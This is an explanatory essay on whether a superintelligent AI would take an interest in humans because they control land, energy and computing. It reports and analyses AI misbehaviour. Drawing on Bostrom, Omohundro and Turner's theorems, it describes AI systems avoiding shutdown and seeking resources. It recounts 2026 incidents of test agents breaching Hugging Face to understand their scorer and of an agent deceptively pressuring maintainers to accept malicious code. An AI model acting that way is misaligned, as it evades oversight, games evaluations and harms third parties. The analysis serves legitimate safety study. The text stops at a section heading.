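# Would a powerful AI be interested in humans because humans control most of the planet's resources?

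## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People have long asked how an artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than humans would treat them. Most writing on the subject asks whether it would help or harm them. The narrower question of whether it would take any interest in them comes first. An AI could have a goal that doesn't involve humans, such as proving theorems or making steel, and so might seem to have no reason to be interested in them.

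One line of reasoning says otherwise. The AI would attend to humans because humans hold nearly everything on Earth that it could use, including land, energy, computers, money and the power to switch it off. In numbered steps:

1. An advanced AI, whatever its goals, will need things in the world or have reason to study them.
2. Humans control most of the things of that kind within its reach.
3. An agent attends to whatever decides its access to what it needs, or shapes the surroundings in which it acts.
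4. So an advanced AI will attend to humans, even if none of its goals concerns them.

No single text seems to state all four steps of the argument. Philosophers and computer scientists who write about AI goals supply the first premise and much of the third. The figures behind the second come from ecologists and agricultural statisticians, most of whom were not thinking about AI. Step 4 concludes only that a powerful AI would be interested in humans, so it would be satisfied equally by an AI that watched humans closely in order to get round them and by one that worked for them.

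### Goals and means

In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. It pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. For someone saving for a house, the money is an instrumental goal, and the house probably is too, since her terminal goal may be comfort or security.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread this vocabulary, says "final" where others say "terminal". *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary on his book about superintelligence, says he never seems to define the term there and suggests that a final goal is one to which an agent tailors everything else it does. It also stresses that Bostrom supposes only that an AI could have final goals this stable and overwhelming, which humans mostly lack.

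Superintelligence means an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that we can't assume such an AI would have better or more interesting goals than ours. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could be very good at all of these and use them to count the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for very complex motives, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that the combinations are possible, which leaves open how easily engineers could give a machine the goal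 they had in mind.

*What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, traces the dispute over this thesis to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that learning about the world tells people how to satisfy their desires without changing them, while Kant's followers expect the desires of rational beings to converge as they learn. If the Kantians are right, a superintelligence might end up with goals quite unlike those its makers gave it. According to the essay, this isn't reassuring, because such minds might converge on values to which humans are irrelevant. Neither view gives a reason to expect a superintelligence to have a goal about humans by default, so the argument from resources can't depend on one.

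The argument, if it works, depends on the means an AI would use to reach its goals. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that some means help with so many different goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made the point earlier, and his *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money for chess books and tutors, so it acquires subgoals that might lead it to break into computers or rob banks. People own the computers, money and books it could use, and people provide the tutoring.

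Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, think premise 1 also holds for an AI that wants only digital things, such as longer proofs or higher scores. In *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that no digital realm exists apart from physical machinery. They compare such an AI to people, who evolved on the surface of the Earth with no particular urge to go a hundred metres below it, but dig enormous pit mines because they want things made of metal.

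It is more certain that an AI would need some resources than how much it would need. Bostrom argues that even an agent with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources indefinitely to check and recheck its count, as long as it gave up nothing that mattered to it by doing so. But he also says that agents without easy ways of gathering and using resources may not find it worth the effort to acquire more, and that rivals of similar power complicate the question in ways nobody fully understands. An early, fairly weak system might therefore want little, perhaps a steady supply of electricity and processor time. That is still enough for premise 1, since people supply both.

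Premise 3 comes from the same thesis. Bostrom expects agents to want many kinds of information for instrumental reasons, and facts about whoever controls a resource are useful to an agent when they could change what it does next. He adds that acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may not bother to learn a subject itself. Premise 3 should therefore be qualified to say that an agent attends to whoever controls a resource in proportion to what it expects to gain from doing so, which is sometimes very little.

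The phrase "or have reason to study them" in premise 1 allows for curiosity, which can also mean two things. Any agent with a goal has some use for knowledge, so it would be curious in a weak sense. An agent that is curious in the stronger sense values learning whether or not it helps with anything else. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity, along with benevolence and humility, among the traits that nobody should assume a superintelligence will have, though he thinks designers might manage to build one that valued such things. For instance, engineers can train a learning system with a curiosity objective, which rewards it for encountering or learning something new. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, intends to do something similar, according to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*.

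### Attention, interest and concern

"Interested in humans" is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement about the argument comes from people switching between its meanings. Take a tenant whose lease runs out in three months. She has an *instrumental interest* in her landlord, because knowing whether he plans to sell would help her keep the flat or find another in time. She might also have an *intrinsic interest* in him, perhaps because he has a strange past, and would enjoy learning about him even if she owned the building. *Concern* means caring how things go for him. If she felt concern and he fell ill, she would mind for his sake, and not only wonder who would inherit the building.

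The four steps imply that an AI would have an instrumental interest in humans and would therefore pay attention to them. Many tenants have this kind of interest in their landlords without being concerned for them. Intrinsic interest would have to come from something like a curiosity objective, and concern would need a separate source.

The landlord's *leverage* is how much worse off the tenant would be without his cooperation. If an identical flat next door is available at the same rent, he has little leverage, however many buildings he owns. Once she buys a house, she no longer needs to pay attention to him.

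### What humans hold

Premise 2 is a factual claim that can be checked for land. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) combined satellite maps with national statistics to sort the world's land by use. The following totals are for 2020, with the percentages and the wilderness figure calculated from the paper's areas.

| Land use, 2020 | Area (million km²) | Share of total |
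|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 15.7 | 12% |
| Grazing land | 47.1 | 36% |
| Forestry | 19.9 | 15% |
| Built-up land | 1.6 | 1% |
| Wilderness | 47.3 | 36% |
| Total | 131.6 | 100% |

So people use about 64% of the land. The grazing figure is the least certain part of that total, because it includes open woodland and land that fit no other category, as well as the pasture in official statistics. *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives only 32 million km² of permanent meadows and pastures for 2023. Using that figure for grazing lowers the share of land in use to roughly 53%. Our World in Data's *Half of the world’s habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024) excludes glaciers, deserts and other barren ground, and finds that farming takes up 44% of the rest. A thousand years ago, farms covered less than 4% of the land free of ice and desert.

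Area is a poor measure of how intensively people use land, so ecologists also use a second one. They estimate how much plant matter would grow each year if nobody used the land, then calculate the share that people harvest or prevent from growing. Matej and colleagues put that share at 19% overall and 68% on cropland. *How Circular Can the Chemical Industry Sector Be(come)?* reports a higher overall estimate of 30% from Richardson and colleagues. Both overall figures rest on a model of a world without land use, which nobody can observe, and either one leaves most plant growth to other organisms. The phrase "most of the planet's resources" is too strong if it means that humans consume most of what the planet produces.

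Among mammals, human dominance is far greater. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts humans at 36% of all mammals by weight, livestock and pets at 59%, and wild mammals at 5%. The estimate for wild land mammals rests on population reports for only about 6% of species and a statistical model for the rest, but those few species account for most of the weight, and according to the article any error would probably shift the wild share by a few percentage points at most. The imbalance is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their animals together. Humans and their animals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half. Mammals are a tiny fraction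 of all living matter, so these figures are more useful as evidence of who shapes the surroundings, the other half of premise 3, than as a measure of resources.

All of these figures measure use, but the argument is about control, the practical power to decide how something is used. Livestock take up 80% of the world's farmland, counting the fields that grow their feed, but they don't control it. A government can also control land without using it, for example by keeping loggers out of an unharvested forest that the table counts as wilderness. Since states claim almost all land outside Antarctica, the share of land that humans control is a good deal higher than 64%.

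Energy and computing matter more to an AI than pasture does. People built every power station, chip factory and data centre, and companies, governments and other human institutions own them. Software already runs much of the equipment inside, but people can overrule it or cut the power. However, ownership isn't quite the same as control. An AI that broke into a data centre, as Omohundro's chess robot might, would control some of its machines without owning them, for as long as nobody noticed.

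"Humans control it" is also vague about which humans. Decisions about a particular data centre belong to its owner's executives, the engineers on shift, the electricity supplier and perhaps a regulator. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips. A herder in Mongolia has some say over a stretch of grassland but none over data centres or chips. If premise 3 is right, an AI that needs processor time has a strong reason to study the few people who allocate it and almost no reason, on that account, to study the herder. The premise that humans hold the resources therefore supports only the conclusion that the AI will attend to some humans.

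How much humans control depends on what counts as "within its reach". Yudkowsky and Soares note in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* that Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so on the scale of the Solar System humans control next to nothing. But they also say that an AI would start out on Earth. Most of what it could reach at first would therefore be things people have built or claimed.

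### Three positions

In the case from dependence, all four steps are true, and an AI would have to understand humans, or at least the ones in charge, to get what it needs. In the case from curiosity, an AI built to learn would find humans worth studying regardless of what they owned. The online forum post *AI Needs Us?* even concludes that the AI would keep humans alive for that reason. In the case for indifference, humans would matter to an AI only briefly, and it would soon think about them no more than people think about ants, turning instead to other AIs and the resources of space.

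## The case from dependence: an AI must understand whoever holds what it needs

The case from dependence assumes only that the AI has a goal, sees far enough ahead to notice that people hold things that would help, and acts on what it notices. The AI may otherwise be indifferent to people.

### Why almost any goal leads to resources

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, calls a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He says he doesn't care what the goal is or how engineers built the system. He argues that a chess robot will try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess when it's off, which makes being turned off a very bad outcome by its own standards. It will also want more space, time, energy and matter, and it will have no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them unless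 its makers have given it one.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2007) calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word, since it suggests an urge that the machine might feel and resist. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, yet they have good reason to do it, because trouble with the tax authorities would interfere with much else they want to do. Like the tenant with her landlord, taxpayers can be interested in the tax office without feeling any affection for it.

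Bostrom also explains why an agent that places no value on its own survival might still protect itself. If its goal concerns the future, it can usually do more to achieve that goal if it continues to exist. Software that can copy itself is a partial exception because losing one copy may matter little to it, a point Omohundro also makes in *Rational agents have universal drives*. But people who could switch off every copy would still matter to it.

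### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument into theorems. They work with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states, each carrying a reward. At each step the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. An agent with γ close to 1 gives the distant future almost as much weight as the next step.

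They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. E is the average over possible rewards. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

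Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, and the higher of two random numbers is 2/3 on average, so its power is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 9/10.

The theorems generalise this. If one state offers all the options of another, possibly under different labels, and some more, it gives the agent at least as much power for "most" rewards. "Most" here means that if you take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle it in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the state with more options as will favour the other. Shutdown leaves the agent with a single option, so an optimal policy will tend to avoid it.

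Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthened the result for one small example, from at least half of the shuffled versions to at least three-quarters. In that example, the agent can stay for good in any of four states, only one of which is shutdown, so shuffling puts the best of those four rewards in a state other than shutdown three times out of four. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one set of rewards in a million would make it best to die immediately.

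Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real AI systems might seek power on a large scale. They use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents and leave the extension to trained systems for later work, such as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

A bigger limitation for the case from dependence is that a Markov decision process has only one decision-maker, and anyone else is treated as part of the agent's environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". An optimal policy is also, by definition, the best one for how the environment actually works, so the agent has nothing left to find out. The theorems can therefore support the claim that an agent would want resources, but not the claim that it would study their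 owners.

### How strong a claim the argument needs

Critics have mostly attacked these works as arguments that AI will take over. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, and that agents could pursue some power without wanting enough to permanently disempower humanity. He says money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

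Thorstad also objects to the way the theorems count options. Suppose someone replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can move around but never leave. If Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, the same theorem implies that the agent will tend to enter it and stay forever. A sophisticated agent presumably wouldn't do this, in which case the number of options is a poor guide to what such an agent will do. Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent by shuffling its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that preference isn't a matter of luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

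These are good objections to using the theorems as evidence of a coming catastrophe. They do less damage to the case from dependence, which needs only the modest claim that an AI would want some things that people hold. Thorstad accepts the human version of that claim, since he hopes his employer will pay him every month. Even an agent that would never take resources by force has reason to understand whoever holds them. If Thorstad is right about counting, though, the claim can't rest on the theorems either. It has to rest on the goals that AI systems actually end up with, and on most of the tasks people give them requiring electricity, processors and somebody's permission.

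In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. He found that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its current desires. Relying on an owner who might refuse leaves something to chance, so such an agent has some reason to learn about owners or to avoid depending on them. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that these agents may favour keeping their options open, but he argues that disempowering humans could close off some options, because the AI would have fewer agents to interact with.

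### From resources to their owners

Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, come close to saying that an AI would have to understand the owners of what it needs. They argue that a superintelligence would recognise that humans don't want it to use their resources and are therefore a threat to its goals. To recognise this, it would already have to know something about humans, but they focus on the threat and say little about this knowledge.

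Omohundro (2008) describes systems that envision the consequences of their actions and choose the actions they believe are most likely to meet their goals. If such a system wants sunlight that falls on an empty patch of the Moon, the consequences of taking it depend mainly on physics, but if it wants electricity that belongs to someone, the consequences also depend on the owner, who might sell, refuse, raise the price or call the police. The system can't rank its options without some guess about how the owner will respond, whether it is considering buying the electricity or stealing it.

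The guess can be very crude. Someone who buys electricity needs to know the tariff, but not who sits on the supplier's board. Prices, contracts and published rules let strangers deal with each other while knowing almost nothing about each other, and an AI could use them in the same way. It would have more reason to study an owner who had discretion, or who held something with no posted price. How much it wanted would also matter. An AI that rented an hour of processor time might need only a price list, but one that wanted a tenth of the world's most advanced chips would have to understand several governments.

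Omohundro gives another reason for an AI to know who it is dealing with. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles, and others can exploit these preferences to take her money. He expects a self-improving AI to remove such flaws before anyone exploits them, if doing so takes few resources. Bostrom thinks this may not be worth the effort, because an agent loses little by having inconsistent beliefs if it never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. The AI would therefore have to know whether anyone around it could exploit its inconsistencies before it could decide whether to remove them.

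### What a fact about the owner is worth

An agent attends to owners in proportion to what it expects to gain, and decision theorists have a way of measuring the gain. The *value of information* is the expected utility of the best action after learning a fact, minus that of the best action without it. With a for an action, f for the fact and U for utility, it looks like this:

Value of information = E[max U(a, f)] − max E[U(a, f)]

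"Max" means choosing the best action, and E means averaging over the possible values of the fact. The term to the left of the minus sign describes an agent that learns the fact before choosing, so it can choose a different action in each case. In the term to the right, the agent has to choose one action without knowing the fact and accept the average result.

Suppose an AI's only terminal goal is knowledge of the universe. It wants time on a large telescope, which it values at 100 units, and a committee of astronomers decides who gets the time. The AI can submit proposal A or proposal B. The committee prefers one of them, and as far as the AI knows, it is equally likely to be either. The preferred proposal would succeed with probability 0.8, and the other with probability 0.2.

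If the AI has to guess, either proposal has a 50% chance of matching the committee's preference, so its expected value is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 units. If it knows the preference, it submits the matching proposal and expects 80 units. Knowing the preference is therefore worth 30 units.

This AI's goal doesn't mention people, but it should be willing to spend up to 30 units' worth of effort to learn what the astronomers on the committee prefer. It might read the committee's past decisions or papers by its members. Even a rumour that was right three times out of four would raise its expected result from 50 units to 65, so it would be worth 15 units of effort. An AI curious only about the stars could therefore become interested in humans.

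Small changes to the example shrink that interest or remove it:

| Situation | Expected value without knowing the preference | Expected value when it knows | Worth of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example as given | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| The AI is already 90% sure that the committee prefers A | 74 | 80 | 6 |
| Another telescope offers time worth 70, but the AI can't pursue both | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| The committee draws lots, and every proposal has an even chance | 50 | 50 | 0 |
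| The AI owns the telescope | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An AI that owned the telescope would be like the tenant who has bought a house. It would get its 100 units whatever the astronomers liked, so it would no longer need to read their papers to get telescope time.

In the lottery case, the astronomers still have leverage, because the AI would lose 50 units of expected value if they shut it out of the draw, but their tastes no longer affect the outcome. Controlling a resource therefore makes its owners worth studying only if their decisions depend on something the AI doesn't yet know and could act on. That is why the value falls to 6 when the AI is already nearly sure. An AI that understood people very well might use that knowledge every day and have little reason to learn more.

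Bostrom uses the same definition and notes that it implies information can't have negative value and a fact that will never affect any decision is worth nothing. He also warns that the model makes assumptions that often fail in the real world. One is that knowledge has no value for its own sake. An AI that wants knowledge might value learning about the committee even if it affected no decision, so the 30 units are only the instrumental part of what it gains. The model also assumes that other agents can't see into this one. In practice, astronomers who discovered that an AI was compiling files on them might turn down both proposals.

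### Switches, rivals and a changing world

Besides telescope time, this AI needs whoever runs its computers to keep it switched on. Suppose it expects to make 50 more applications worth 80 units each, or 4,000 in total. A 1% risk that somebody shuts it down before the first one lowers its expected total by 40, which is more than it would gain by knowing the committee's preference. Now suppose that it acquires the telescope and expects 100 units from each of 50 sessions. The same risk now lowers its expected total by 50. The AI no longer needs to know what the astronomers like, but it has slightly more reason than before to know what worries the engineers who could shut it down. Turner and colleagues mention a similar small example from Atari games, in which avoiding virtual death helps both a program rewarded for curiosity and one trying to complete the game.

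People can also build other AIs, which could compete for the same resources. Bostrom notes that a late starter may have nothing left to acquire if competing agents have already secured the resources within reach. A rival could book the telescope first, or persuade the observatory to sell. An AI that foresaw this would want to know which laboratories were training new systems and what they were training them to do.

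People also change the world that an AI is trying to predict. Even if it wanted nothing from people, an AI that only wanted to forecast floods would have to predict where they will build dams, drain marshes and clear forests, since they use most of the land. This reason to understand people is stronger for a goal that concerns the Earth than for one that concerns distant galaxies, though satellites and city lights interfere with astronomy too.

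Buying the telescope wouldn't remove any of these reasons. They could weaken later if the AI ran its own power supply or if people lost the ability to build a serious rival.

### A few people or everybody

Dependence gives an AI little reason to be interested in humanity as a whole. The committee that controls a telescope it needs might have a dozen members. Even counting the engineers who run the computers and everyone important at the leading laboratories, the AI has reason to think about no more than a few thousand of the world's roughly eight billion people.

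Defenders of the case from dependence could reply that the people in charge depend on others. The committee needs money from whoever funds the observatory, and if that is a government, the government needs votes. An AI may also be unsure who will be in charge in ten years, so it has reason to learn a little about many people. Some things it needs to predict, such as the price of electricity, depend on the choices of millions of people.

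An AI would need to understand the people who control what it needs, but this seems to give it little reason to be interested in most of them as individuals. A grid operator can predict the evening peak in demand without knowing who is using the electricity. An AI could deal with most people in the same way, much as an insurer deals with drivers, and closely study only the few whose individual decisions could help or stop it. Those few would change whenever the AI needed something else or the power to decide passed to other people.

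### Two incidents from 2026

For most of its history, this argument had no real cases to draw on. In August 2026, two organisations published reports about AI agents that went to great lengths to learn about whatever stood between them and success.

The previous month, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave outside investigators access to its records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the automated scorer decided whether they had passed, rather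 than to steal the answers.

The agents had no use for Hugging Face in itself. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*, they wanted solutions to the test, which would make the company a means to a slightly different end. METR had access to the agents' recorded reasoning, so its account of the motive deserves more weight. However, its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their data was also missing some of the activity.

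The incident fits the third premise of the case from dependence well. The scorer controlled what the agents were trying to get, and they put enormous effort into understanding it. They got it partly wrong, since they believed it would check how they had arrived at their answers, and METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented that check. The incident shows agents taking an interest in whatever decides their success, but because the scorer was a program, it doesn't show an interest in people in particular.

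The other report, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), does involve people. It describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times with seven AI models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, which needed the approval of the project's maintainers. The agent researched the maintainers and then used deception to pressure one of them, who refused.

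This is uncomfortably similar to the case of the telescope committee. The agent needed something that only a few people could grant, so it tried to learn who they were. It showed no interest in anyone else, and its attention did not benefit the maintainers. AISI says the agent acted to complete its assigned task and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

This is mostly one case, though, with a few smaller ones. Of the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI counted, 17 came from a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI had switched off some of the usual safety filters and allowed access to the open internet. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it couldn't succeed without going beyond its instructions, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI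 also can't be sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. If it thought the maintainers were characters in a test, it was still modelling people to reach its goal, but it may have treated them as parts of a puzzle. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American.

Neither incident shows how often similar ones would happen elsewhere. The article *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, says of the Hugging Face attack that measuring such failures can help people build protections but doesn't show how likely a future catastrophe is.

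It is harder still to draw conclusions about a superintelligence. People set these agents their tasks and built the obstacles in their way, so the agents naturally ended up studying things that people had made or decided. They had also learned from human writing, in which the normal way to get something is to influence the person in charge. Their behaviour might owe as much to that as to any calculation about who held what they needed. They were also too weak to do without the scorer or the maintainer. A superintelligence might be able to rewrite the whole software project itself, and then it wouldn't need the maintainer's approval.

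## The case from curiosity: humans as the most interesting thing within reach

A superintelligence that no longer needed anything from people might still find them interesting. Elon Musk has based a safety plan on this idea. Since founding xAI in 2023, he has argued that the safest AI would be one that wants to understand the universe, because it would find a universe with humans more interesting than one without them.

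### Musk's argument from 2023 to 2026

Musk presented the plan in a nearly two-hour talk on Twitter in July 2023. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports that he called a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" AI the safest kind to build. He thought a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the Solar System, probably even combined.

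Musk also objected to the alternative, which is to program morality into an AI. Someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and he worried about the "Waluigi effect", named after a video-game character who is the opposite of another, Luigi. The idea is that an AI that has learned what good behaviour looks like has also learned what its opposite looks like, and a small push might flip it from one to the other. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander sympathises with the first objection but sees little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard to be anti-Nazi, and it refused when he tried to get it to praise Hitler. He adds that if the effect were real, it would threaten Musk's plan too, since a curious AI could flip into one that preferred moon rocks to people.

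Musk gave the fullest version of his argument in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It goes roughly like this:

1. xAI wants its AI, Grok, to have the aim of understanding the universe.
2. Nothing can understand the universe unless it exists and is curious, so Grok would want intelligence to last and spread.
3. One of the things there is to understand is where humanity will go next.
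4. Eliminating humanity would destroy that information, and would free up only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots.
5. So Grok would want humanity to continue and expand.

He called these probabilities rather than certainties, and said that trying to give Grok this aim was better than not trying.

Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees expand. Musk answered that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but had instead set aside protected zones for them. He had used the same comparison as a warning in an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, saying that humans pushed other primates into very small habitats after becoming much smarter than them. Both descriptions are accurate, and most people would hope that AI treats humans better than that.

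His later statements are harder to reconcile. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), he said that a truth-seeking, curious AI would "foster humanity". When the interviewer reminded him that he had once expected people to end up as pet Labradors at best, he said that Labradors are pretty happy creatures. In 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese translation of his October interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, he says that a curious AI would support humans to see what they become. He later says that a superintelligence probably won't care about us at all, and may leave us alone in our habitat as we do chimpanzees. Both could be true of an AI that was interested in humans but not concerned for them. He also joked in that interview, "I hope AI is nice to us," according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’*.

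By December 2026, Musk wanted AI to have certain values as well as curiosity. In an interview with Tablet magazine, which 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) presents in Chinese, he says that a superintelligence would watch the wars and alliances of nations and take notes, much as we do with rival groups of chimpanzees. But he also says that people should instil values in AI, including freedom of action, thought and speech, and he praises a proposal he once heard for an AI that maximises the freedom of action of all humans, so long as they don't harm one another. He admits that these values aren't universal. In 2023 he had asked whose morality an AI should have, and the morality he proposes here is largely his own. An AI built to maximise human freedom would have a terminal goal about humans, so it wouldn't need to find them interesting to pay attention to them.

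### What human control adds

Musk's five steps don't depend on humans controlling resources. If humans lost every power station and data centre tomorrow, their future would be at least as interesting as it is now. Musk expects them to lose control. He told Patel that human intelligence would at some point be less than 1% of the total, and that he found it hard to imagine humans in charge of AI after that. He offers a reason for an AI to pay attention to humans once they have nothing it needs, which the case from dependence cannot provide.

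Human control can still strengthen the argument, although Musk doesn't use it this way in these interviews. People use most of the land, so an AI curious about the Earth would often encounter the effects of human decisions, even if it had no special interest in people. Whether a stretch of rainforest will still be standing in twenty years may depend more on the price of soybeans and the result of an election than on anything in the forest. Unlike the flood-forecasting AI in the case from dependence, which studies people because it has a use for the forecasts, a curious AI would study them to learn about what it can't yet predict, and on Earth that is often something people are doing.

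This version also has weaknesses. People often make land easier to predict. A maize field holds one main species, which the farmer sows in rows at about the same time every year, while the meadow it replaced might have held dozens. Many hard-to-predict things, such as the next large earthquake, usually have little to do with humans. And if an AI took over most of the land and kept humans in a reserve, human decisions would explain only what happened in the reserve. The argument would then depend on the AI finding humans interesting in themselves, as Musk says it would.

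### Valuing humans for their explanations

Musk wasn't the first to argue that an AI could come to value humans because of a goal that doesn't mention them. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed an AI that liked simplicity would come to love people for their skill at simplifying.

He might have in mind discoveries like those in astronomy. Astronomers once needed long tables to record where the planets had been. Kepler replaced much of that data with a few rules about elliptical orbits, and Newton then explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples. An AI that valued discoveries like these might value the species that keeps making them.

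Schmidhuber's AI would want people for their work in finding simple explanations, whereas Musk's would want to watch them. Schmidhuber's argument is therefore closer to the case from dependence, with the AI relying on people for explanations instead of electricity. It has the same problem, because an AI much better than Newton at finding laws would have no use for human physicists. It could also keep the theories without keeping the people who thought of them. A defender of Schmidhuber could reply that human behaviour still needs a simple explanation, which may be true, but this supports Musk's argument instead, because it gives the AI a reason to study humans rather than to value their skill at simplifying.

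### Fruit flies and chimpanzees

Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity is usually bad for the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them to see what happens.

How a curious AI would treat humans probably depends on what it is curious about. A geneticist who wants to know how genes work breeds and kills fruit flies. But a field biologist who wants to know how chimpanzees live in the wild has to leave them mostly alone, because interfering would change their behavior. An AI that wanted to know how humanity would develop on its own would have a similar reason to leave humans mostly alone.

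This reply doesn't fully answer Alexander, since an AI curious about everything would have the geneticist's questions as well. With eight billion people, it could experiment on a few million and still leave plenty undisturbed to observe. Chimpanzee reserves are also weak evidence for Musk's view, because people protect chimpanzees at least partly out of concern for them.

Curiosity about how something turns out doesn't require wanting it to turn out well. When Musk launched a new version of Grok in July 2025, he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that he then said he would like to be alive to see it happen even if AI turned out to be bad. Musk describes himself as very pro-human and presumably would mind a great deal if that happened, but an AI with only his curiosity wouldn't.

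### When interest runs out

Alexander expects a curious AI to lose interest in human flourishing the way scientists lost interest in happy rats. Scientists have occasionally made colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, he says, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. After a thousand years of studying human flourishing, the AI might prefer to learn about intelligent lizard-people.

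In the telescope example, too, learning the committee's preference was worth much less to an AI that was already nearly sure of it. Musk could reply that humanity, unlike a colony of rats, keeps producing things nobody has seen before. He expects humanity to spread to other planets, which would give an AI much more to watch. But an AI that thought thousands of times faster than people would wait a long time, by its own standards, between novelties. It could work on other projects and check on humanity now and then, which would take little of its attention but would still require keeping humanity going.

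Musk suspects that we may be living in a simulation, and he told Patel that whoever runs it would end it if it became boring, as people do with their own simulations. His own theory fits Alexander's worry, because if it is right, being interesting keeps humans alive only until something more interesting comes along.

### Copies instead of people

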